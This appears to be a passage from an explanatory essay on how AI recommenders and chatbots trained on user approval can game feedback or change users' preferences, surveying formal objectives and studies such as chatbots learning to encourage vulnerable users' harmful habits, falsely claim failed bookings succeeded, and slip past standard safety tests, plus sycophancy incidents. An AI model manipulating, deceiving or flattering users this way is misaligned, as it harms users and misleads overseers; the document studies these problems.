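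| Number of steps | Do nothing, under any of the three | Always show a video: real-time reward | Always show a video: final reward | Always show a video: initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 400 | −400 |

Under real-time reward, the first video gets a reward of -100 because natural Bob rates it, and each later one gets 100 because changed Bob does. After two steps the videos' rewards total 0, which is 20 less than inaction. With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

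Under final reward, a single step is enough to make the recommender change what Bob wants, because he rates the video using the preferences it gave him. The recommender leaves his preferences alone under initial reward.

A defender of real-time reward might reply that if the ratings are right, many good evenings outweigh one bad one. If that seems wrong, perhaps natural Bob hasn't objected strongly enough. Over 100 steps, he would have to rate the first video below −8,900 for inaction to score higher. But if natural Bob can make his ratings more extreme to get his way, so can changed Bob, and neither has any reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding the two Bobs' ratings also assumes that they are on the same scale, as Pettigrew's weighted sum did for Dana's.

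### What existing training methods resemble

Some existing methods have objectives similar to these three, though they don't mention changing preferences. For example, training a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period is similar to maximising real-time reward, because people click on what they want at the time.

Standard RLHF can resemble final reward if each token, or small piece of text, counts as a step. An annotator reads a whole response before judging it, and by then flattery or a confident tone may have affected their judgement. If the whole response counts as one step, RLHF looks more like an objective that considers only the immediate reward.

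Initial reward resembles a two-stage method in which developers first learn what someone wants and then train a system on long simulated conversations, scoring every turn with what they learned. For a chatbot that collects user ratings, optimising the sum of ratings given after each reply would be close to real-time reward, while optimising a single rating at the end of the conversation would be closer to final reward.

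The comparisons are loose because they assume that the system can identify a person's cognitive state, that people change in the same ways, and that training covers the full range of people and situations. In practice, a reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues think this mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's earlier and later selves.

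### Lock-in

Initial reward protects Bob only if the system first learns his preferences while he is in his natural state. If it learns them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy videos forever. Even if he returns to his natural state and wants to be left alone, the system will change him back. This is lock-in, in which a system keeps a person at the preferences they had when it learned them.

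A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot learned his preferences at that point, it might encourage those patterns even if he would soon have questioned them without it. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because a patient locked into those patterns may confirm his old preferences.

A second example comes from Overcooked, a video game in which a human player and a robot make soup together. In the version Carroll and colleagues imagine, the player earns a small bonus for doing a job they like, and doing a job makes them like it more. Each time the player delivers an onion or a plate, their taste moves halfway towards liking only that item. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes only onions can earn two more bonus points per soup than someone who likes only plates.

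Suppose the player starts out liking only plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward might block the plates until the player gives up, carries onions instead and comes to enjoy it. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to prevent this change. If the player picks up an onion while crossing the kitchen, the robot might block the pot, even though the onion would help finish a soup worth 25 points. Delivering the onion would shift the player's taste halfway towards onions, and the player would then want to carry more of them, which the original taste does not reward.

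The player comes to like onions by carrying them. One robot causes this liking and the other prevents it. Each does so because it raises the score, and neither leaves the player free to form a taste by playing.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues adapt the example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

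If the assistant maximises initial reward, the ambitious Derek rates every step. The best policy is then to talk him into poetry and encourage him to stay with it indefinitely. This objective ignores the ratings of the poet Derek, who rates each of those steps at −10.

The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences. It pushes him into poetry because the ambitious Derek values being a poet, and living as a poet changes him. Freezing a learned model of someone's preferences, as in the proposal described earlier, therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will stay the same. The −10 could be replaced by any negative number, so there is no limit to how unhappy the later Derek could be.

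Final reward leads to an even stranger policy. The assistant keeps Derek in poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He becomes ambitious again, so when he judges the whole period, he approves of his years as a poet. Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves him alone, because the poet's unhappiness counts as he experiences it.

### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Under real-time reward, the video that changes Bob is worth showing only if there are at least three steps, so designers might try to prevent such influence by making the system plan fewer steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 supports part of this idea.

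In a simple world with two possible reward functions and no chance events, the person starts with one function, and a particular action in a state the system can reach switches them permanently to the other. Suppose the highest average reward per step the system can earn after the switch, as rated by the new self, exceeds the highest it can earn without the switch, as rated by the old self. Then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will cause the switch.

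In the proof, reaching the switch takes a limited number of steps, so the system can lose only a limited amount by doing so. After that, it gains at least a fixed amount per step on average. However small that amount is, the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. The first video puts the recommender 110 points behind inaction, and each later video gains back 90. Suppose that changed Bob rated each video at only 11, one point more than natural Bob gives to being left alone. Each later video would gain back only one point, and changing him would beat inaction once the horizon reached 112 steps.

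A system that serves a group can have a similar incentive. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, so a system could have a reason to make people's preferences more alike. Carroll and colleagues point out that in one earlier model of collective decisions, the best policy may start with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions make people's later preferences agree.

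Shortening the horizon can remove influence that takes many steps to carry out or to increase reward, but it can also leave the harm from influence out of the calculation. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. Suppose a trusting reader rates a day of real news at 5 and a day of clickbait at 8, while a disillusioned reader rates everything at 1. A recommender that maximizes only today's rating chooses clickbait. Over two days, clickbait first gives 8 + 1 = 9, while news followed by clickbait gives 5 + 8 = 13. The better plan still ends with clickbait because the loss of trust comes after the scoring stops. A recommender that makes a new two-day plan every morning never carries out the second day of any plan, so it keeps serving news.

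YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover that it can make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues leave open to what extent deployed recommenders learn such strategies.

There may be no safe horizon between these two dangers. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually turning negative. Influence is the best choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Real cases are unlikely to be so contrived, but a designer who prevents one kind of influence by changing the horizon can easily encourage another.

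It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Although the recommender made one choice at a time, this prediction depended on what it would show next. If developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would produce.

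### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in Bob's table. They also test objectives that use the person's natural development, a short horizon or one chosen self, as well as their own proposal, ParetoUD. Bob starts in his natural state unless the table lists a different starting state.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong | What Bob gets |
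|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as they are then | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy | Conspiracy videos, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | The system can produce the self that judges it | Conspiracy videos, even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Lock-in, or misery for a later self | No videos, or videos forever if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
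| Natural shifts reward | The self the person would have been at each step under inaction | It can't use any better judgement that the system helps the person reach, and it can still change them | No videos |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not change how their preferences develop | It may permit little beyond inaction | No videos |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system | No videos, or more videos if he is already a conspiracy theorist |
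| Privileged reward | One self the designer chooses | The designer may choose badly, and serving the chosen self can still change the person | No videos if the designer chooses natural Bob, videos if changed Bob |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often only inaction passes | No videos |

Most of these objectives protect natural Bob, so they look better than they are if his is the only case considered. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all leave him alone but push Derek into poetry. Natural shifts reward fails Derek because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so his ambitious self rates every step. Real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, though it leaves Derek alone.

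Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves both men alone and the designer doesn't have to choose the right self, but only because the system does nothing in either case. A constrained recommender could still choose between two films if neither would affect Bob's tastes, but it could not introduce him to a kind of film he would come to love, because that would influence him.

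Carroll and colleagues mark which outcomes they find acceptable but grant that readers may disagree, as the ambitious Derek would. The examples show that every objective either leads to influence that many people would object to or leaves the system with very little to do. They don't show how often either problem arises among real users.

### Acting only when every self agrees

ParetoUD allows influence when all of a person's possible selves would accept the result. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as inaction:

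$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy, which always passes because it is at least as good as itself. ParetoUD therefore also requires the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some self and at least as good for all the rest.

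For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade them to choose either career. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but in either one they would still agree with their undecided self that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD allows the assistant to recommend either career.

This method never adds one self's ratings to another's, so it doesn't matter whether their scales match. It also extends a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which a nudge passes only if the person judges it beneficial both before and after it. But ParetoUD gives the assistant no reason to choose one of Taylor's careers over the other, so the choice may depend on an arbitrary tie-break.

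ParetoUD permits only inaction in Bob's case. Natural Bob assigns inaction a reward of 10 per step, and a single video at any point would lower his total reward by 110. Changed Bob would welcome the video, but natural Bob's objection is enough to rule it out.

The requirement also covers selves that the system could produce but never would. Suppose the recommender could turn Bob into a fanatic who hates history documentaries, which both natural Bob and changed Bob enjoy. The fanatic would have a veto over documentaries even if he never came to exist. A more persuasive system can produce more selves, so it may have fewer policies that satisfy them all.

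Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is often too cautious to be useful. They add that if no action would be unambiguously good, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for a feed that spreads conspiracy theories, but less so for a therapist or a teacher, whose purpose is to change people in ways they may not welcome at first.

ParetoUD can also permit influence that seems wrong. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than his target. An assistant could make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two, the amount he originally wanted. Each of his possible selves rates this policy at least as highly as inaction, so ParetoUD recommends it. Charlie then rates his situation at −5 a day, compared with −1 before, because he is anxious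 and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and say the outcome is hard to assess. It shows that a person's possible selves can agree on a result even if nobody has checked whether the method was honest.

A less strict approach would limit the amount of influence instead of requiring agreement. *Constructive Alignment* proposes measuring how far a person's expected preferences differ from those they would have under a baseline policy, then limiting both the total difference over time and the shift in any single step. If the system can't observe preferences directly, it can compare the choices they would lead to in a fixed situation. These limits would allow a teacher to change a student slowly even if one possible self objected, but they restrict only the size and speed of a change, so they could allow a slow drift into conspiracy theories as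 well as a slowly acquired love of opera.

### Putting Bob's mind into the state

One objection is that none of this requires a new model. If we include Bob's cognitive state in the state of the world, a single fixed reward function can give a video −100 when he is natural and 100 when he is changed. This is the same fix considered earlier for Ruth's taste in opera.

The objection is right that a single reward function is always available. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any objective, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. Its state records the whole history, and its only reward comes at the end and equals the total that the objective assigns to that history. But the designer has to choose the objective first, and the construction works equally well for an objective under which the recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and for one under which it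 leaves him alone.

If the designer rates each step using only the person's current cognitive state, the result is real-time reward, which can favour something that every self opposes. Suppose that a person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their changed self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so real-time reward favours influence.

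Someone who thinks these numbers measure happiness might accept this, because the changed self is happier whatever happens. But the changed self's ratings are the original ratings plus 20. RLHF comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, so they can't detect the added 20, which is the system's only reason for changing the person.

### Diana's personal trainer

Another objection is that Bob's case is easy. The recommender made him a conspiracy theorist, so his later ratings shouldn't count. A sensible designer would use natural Bob's reward function and ignore the conspiracy theorist's.

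Carroll and colleagues answer with the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and energetic Diana rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100. She wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

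These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two people change in the same way, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them alike. A rule that disregards the preferences of changed Bob must also disregard those of energetic Diana and leave her on the couch, while a rule that follows energetic Diana's preferences must also show Bob the videos. Many people would want a rule that protects Bob and helps Diana, but the formal description doesn't distinguish the two cases.

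The argument assumes that the trainer should nudge Diana, and Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that it should. They worry that nudging her would be paternalistic, and they rate leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. A cautious designer could therefore use initial reward in both cases without doing anything clearly wrong. But that caution would be much worse for a patient who dreads a treatment and would later be grateful for it.

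Another reply is that the description leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness. They doubt that designers could ever obtain all the relevant information, especially in the form of reward numbers, and think current methods could quite plausibly learn similar numbers in both cases. For a particular product, a designer can decide which self to trust. But a general assistant or a social media feed will encounter many such cases that nobody anticipated, and will have to apply the same rule to all of them.

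A better model could distinguish Bob from Diana by what each believes. Bob's enthusiasm presumably depends on false claims in the videos, while Diana need not believe anything false to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues mention that each step could be rated as the person would rate it if their beliefs were correct. This would probably discount changed Bob's ratings but not energetic Diana's. The designer would still have to separate people's beliefs from their preferences, which current reward learning doesn't do, and decide which beliefs are correct. Even then, Derek's case might remain unsolved, because a man can know that poetry will make him miserable and still want to be a poet.

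## A feed and a chatbot trained on their users' approval

Bob's invented ratings show which strategies an objective favours, but not whether a system would find them in training. Some evidence on that comes from social media feeds and chatbots, which companies often train on signs of approval such as clicks, hearts and thumbs-up.

A system can raise its approval score in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can game the feedback by winning approval without providing what the approval is supposed to indicate, or it can change the person so that they approve of things they would not otherwise have wanted. Suppose Ruth's assistant gets a point for every suggestion she accepts. It could game this score by suggesting each evening that she lock the front door, which she was going to do anyway. It could change her by making her so fond of opera that she accepts every opera it suggests. Only the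 second strategy can be steering, because the first doesn't change her preferences.

### Forecasting what a feed will do to its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers forecast how a recommender will change its users' preferences before releasing it. They tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check a forecast.

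In the simulation, a user's taste at step $t$ is a direction $u_t$, and each item $x$ has a direction too. The item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, which is high when the two directions agree and negative when they are opposed. The recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one, with a probability that rises with its value:

$$P(x \mid u_t) \propto e^{\beta\, u_t^\top x}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently a user picks good matches, and it depends on the user's taste. It peaks at 1 in one region of tastes and at 4 in another. Offered two items worth 1 and 0 that are equally common in the list, a user at the first peak picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user at the second peak does so 98% of the time. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users towards the second peak.

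The users' tastes can change because they adapt to their feed. Each user learns what to expect from the feed and drifts towards tastes that such a feed would satisfy, while trying not to give up too much of what they enjoy now. For example, someone whose feed fills up with cooking videos starts to like cooking.

The recommender's designer sees only the lists and the clicks. To learn from them how tastes change, the researchers trained a neural network in three steps:

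1. The network takes a user's past lists and clicks and outputs probabilities for the user's next taste.
2. The choice formula combines these with the next list to give a probability for each possible click.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the clicks that users actually made as likely as possible.

The training data don't include users' tastes. The network learns how tastes change because wrong guesses about them lead to wrong predictions of clicks. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, it predicted tastes almost as well as a method that was given the true rule for how they change.

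To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it interact with the network instead of people. The recommender chooses a list, the network simulates a click based on its estimate of the user's taste, and the list and click are added to the history for the next step. Repeating this many times shows how a whole population's tastes would change.

The forecast then needs a baseline, ideally how people's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. As a rough substitute, Carroll and colleagues used the changes that occur when recommendations are random, which they called natural preference shifts. These serve as the feed's inaction baseline.

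They also used natural shifts to restrain the recommender. The penalised version maximises the sum of three scores for every item a user picks:

$$\sum_t \left( u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{nat}})^\top x_t \right)$$

The first term uses the person's current taste, the second their initial taste, and the third the taste they would have by now if the recommendations had been random. An item that appeals only to a taste the recommender has created scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. The table shows average totals for four recommenders.

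| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over a long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans over a long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty maximises real-time reward, and it affected its users much as Bob's recommender affected him. Its recommendations best satisfied the tastes users had at each moment, but had slightly negative value by the tastes they started with. It drew most users into one narrow range of tastes, while random recommendations let them drift in the opposite direction.

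The recommender that planned only for the next click pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. Its influence was a side effect, since it gained nothing from their later tastes. The long-horizon system's extra influence is better evidence of steering, because the main difference between the two was that this system could benefit from the tastes it produced.

The penalty removed most of this effect but lowered the long-horizon system's score on current tastes by about 30%. The penalised system also scored better on initial tastes than on current ones, so it seems to have kept serving tastes that people had partly moved away from. For someone discovering or forming a new taste, that would be a mild form of lock-in.

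These results show that steering can arise in training, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the rule by which users change, gave all users similar tastes at the start, and set $\beta$ so that shifting those tastes would increase the reward. They say that real users probably change in more complicated ways, and that the method needs a formula for how people choose, which would be hard to get right in practice.

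The recommenders in the table also trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When the researchers trained them on the network's imitation of those users instead, the penalty still raised the long-horizon system's score, judged by users' initial tastes, from −1.24 to 5.61. But the network's forecasts could be too favourable. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table would score 1.28 on the same measure, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

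Random recommendations are not neutral either. If most of the available videos are angry, a random feed will be mostly angry, and the "natural" shift may be towards liking anger.

### Chatbots and simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, training made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of replies that had won approval.

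The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do | Gaming or changing the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a user about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | Encourage the habit | Gaming, since the user already wanted this |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Mostly gaming, through a false belief |
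| Advising a user who is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice after which the user tried it and had a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it | Changes what the user does, and perhaps what they want |
| Answering political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Gaming |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had shown little of it outside the advice setting. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

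The advice setting comes closest to steering. The simulated users were undecided, the chatbot moved them towards acting, and they later rated it higher because of the result. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because the program guaranteed that the harmful choice would turn out pleasantly. The conversations also ended after two exchanges, which is too short to tell whether a preference lasted.

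In the first setting, many users would presumably mark down bad advice, so the researchers divided the simulated users into a gullible or dependent group, who would approve of harmful encouragement, and an independent group, who would not. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the conversations no longer described those users as gullible.

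Treating the two groups differently earns approval from both, so the training reinforces it. The difference in treatment also makes the problem hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its answer.

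The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to game the feedback by trying to talk users out of wanting the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

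The researchers told the simulated users to reward bad advice, which is a fair reason not to read the results as a forecast. But they didn't tell the chatbot to single out vulnerable users, or to replace a lie with a subtler tactic. Whether real training would produce the same behaviour depends on whether even a few real users reward harmful replies, and on how much the developer relies on their ratings.

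The chatbot learned all this in conversations of one or two exchanges, so it did not need to plan far ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. A short horizon therefore gives little protection against gaming, even if it can prevent some steering.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, and added its score to two others, for helpfulness and safety.

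They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of gaming, because users had not come to want shorter conversations. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times in a row to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The chatbot was producing something that usually accompanies approval,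 much as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of its ladder.

Some of the 28% increase may have come from people preferring the new replies, which were also more cheerful, rather than from gaming. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be much of what people want. Counting hearts can't distinguish between these explanations, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed.

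Han and colleagues also found that their reward model could predict how many hearts a new version would receive. Across ten earlier versions that hadn't been trained on hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes seen in live tests. They suggest using it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Choosing versions by their predicted approval also optimises for approval, even if approval plays no part in training.

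### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval influenced OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, by both routes. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and started withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

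The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

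OpenAI admitted in its first public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

This episode is evidence of gaming, because users gave the model good ratings for agreeing with them, which isn't what the ratings were meant to measure. OpenAI's account contains no evidence about whether anyone's preferences changed, and the full release lasted only a few days. The episode is also weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed.

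OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and rewarding the less sycophantic ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on replies to people in distress. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%.

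These large improvements show that developers can train against a kind of gaming once they can measure it. But the sycophancy scores measure only individual replies. An assistant could pass every such test and still change what someone wants over a year of reasonable-sounding conversations.

### When people approve of being told what to value

More direct evidence of what users reward comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

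In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then saying "it wasn't me". These users had noticed that something was wrong and often regretted what they had done, whereas people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know that it is false.

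Training on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for taking over people's judgement. But developers don't usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite the chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Selecting replies by its scores made the harmful ones neither much more nor much less common.

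The researchers treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and count a value judgement as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's values. This standard suits discovery, but is harder to apply to someone like Dana, who is trying to acquire a value. If she began to speak warmly of family life after a long talk with a chatbot, a reader of the transcript could not tell whether she had lost sight of what she cared about or was coming to care about something new. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone's values over time.

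### Field experiments on social media

Better evidence of changes in people comes from experiments that survey users before and after altering their feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran one on the social network X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a feed of posts selected by an algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks.

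People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one developed more conservative views than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties didn't measurably change, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

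Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Gauthier and colleagues think this partly explains the difference, because those accounts would go on appearing in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't.

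This matters for inaction baselines, because turning a system off today doesn't show what a person would have been like without it. They keep the habits and contacts they acquired while using it. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable political effects, but they may have missed influence that had already happened.

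The difference may also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence for reasons the researchers couldn't measure, though adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the effect. For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed. The results apply to X and its algorithm as they were in 2023.

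The experiment shows that the algorithm influenced people relative to a chronological feed, but it doesn't show steering. People used X more when the algorithm was on, but that could be because it favoured popular posts, which had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The results don't show that making people more conservative benefited the algorithm, or that it promoted conservative posts for that reason. The shift also need not involve fundamental preferences, since someone who reads more about crime may simply come to believe that it is more common.

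Researchers have also tried to change users' attitudes deliberately. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept their normal feeds. The rest got one of five algorithms that promoted or added material such as constructive posts, posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, or reliable news. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

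On average, the alternative algorithms narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This effect is small, but the gap had been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might have a larger effect. The researchers found no change in well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

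Users' approval and time spent were poor guides to whether the new feeds were good for people. Users reported slightly worse experiences with them, and spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If each platform had judged the same algorithms only by time spent, X would have kept them and the other two would have dropped them, regardless of how the algorithms affected people's feelings about their opponents.

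## Measured changes in people's moral judgements and values

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, even when nobody is trying to influence them. If researchers survey someone before and after a conversation with a chatbot, some answers will probably differ whatever the chatbot said. To work out how much of the difference the chatbot caused, they need to know how much answers change without a chatbot conversation.

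### How often people contradict themselves

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured changes in people's moral judgements using imaginary decisions about kidney transplants. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney, and participants chose who should get it. It gave eight facts about each patient, such as their years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life they would gain and any violent crimes.

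Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed only their answers.

When people were asked the same question repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when equal numbers of facts favoured each patient.

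The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. The longer the time between two sessions, the less closely the two models' predictions matched on new pairs of patients, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

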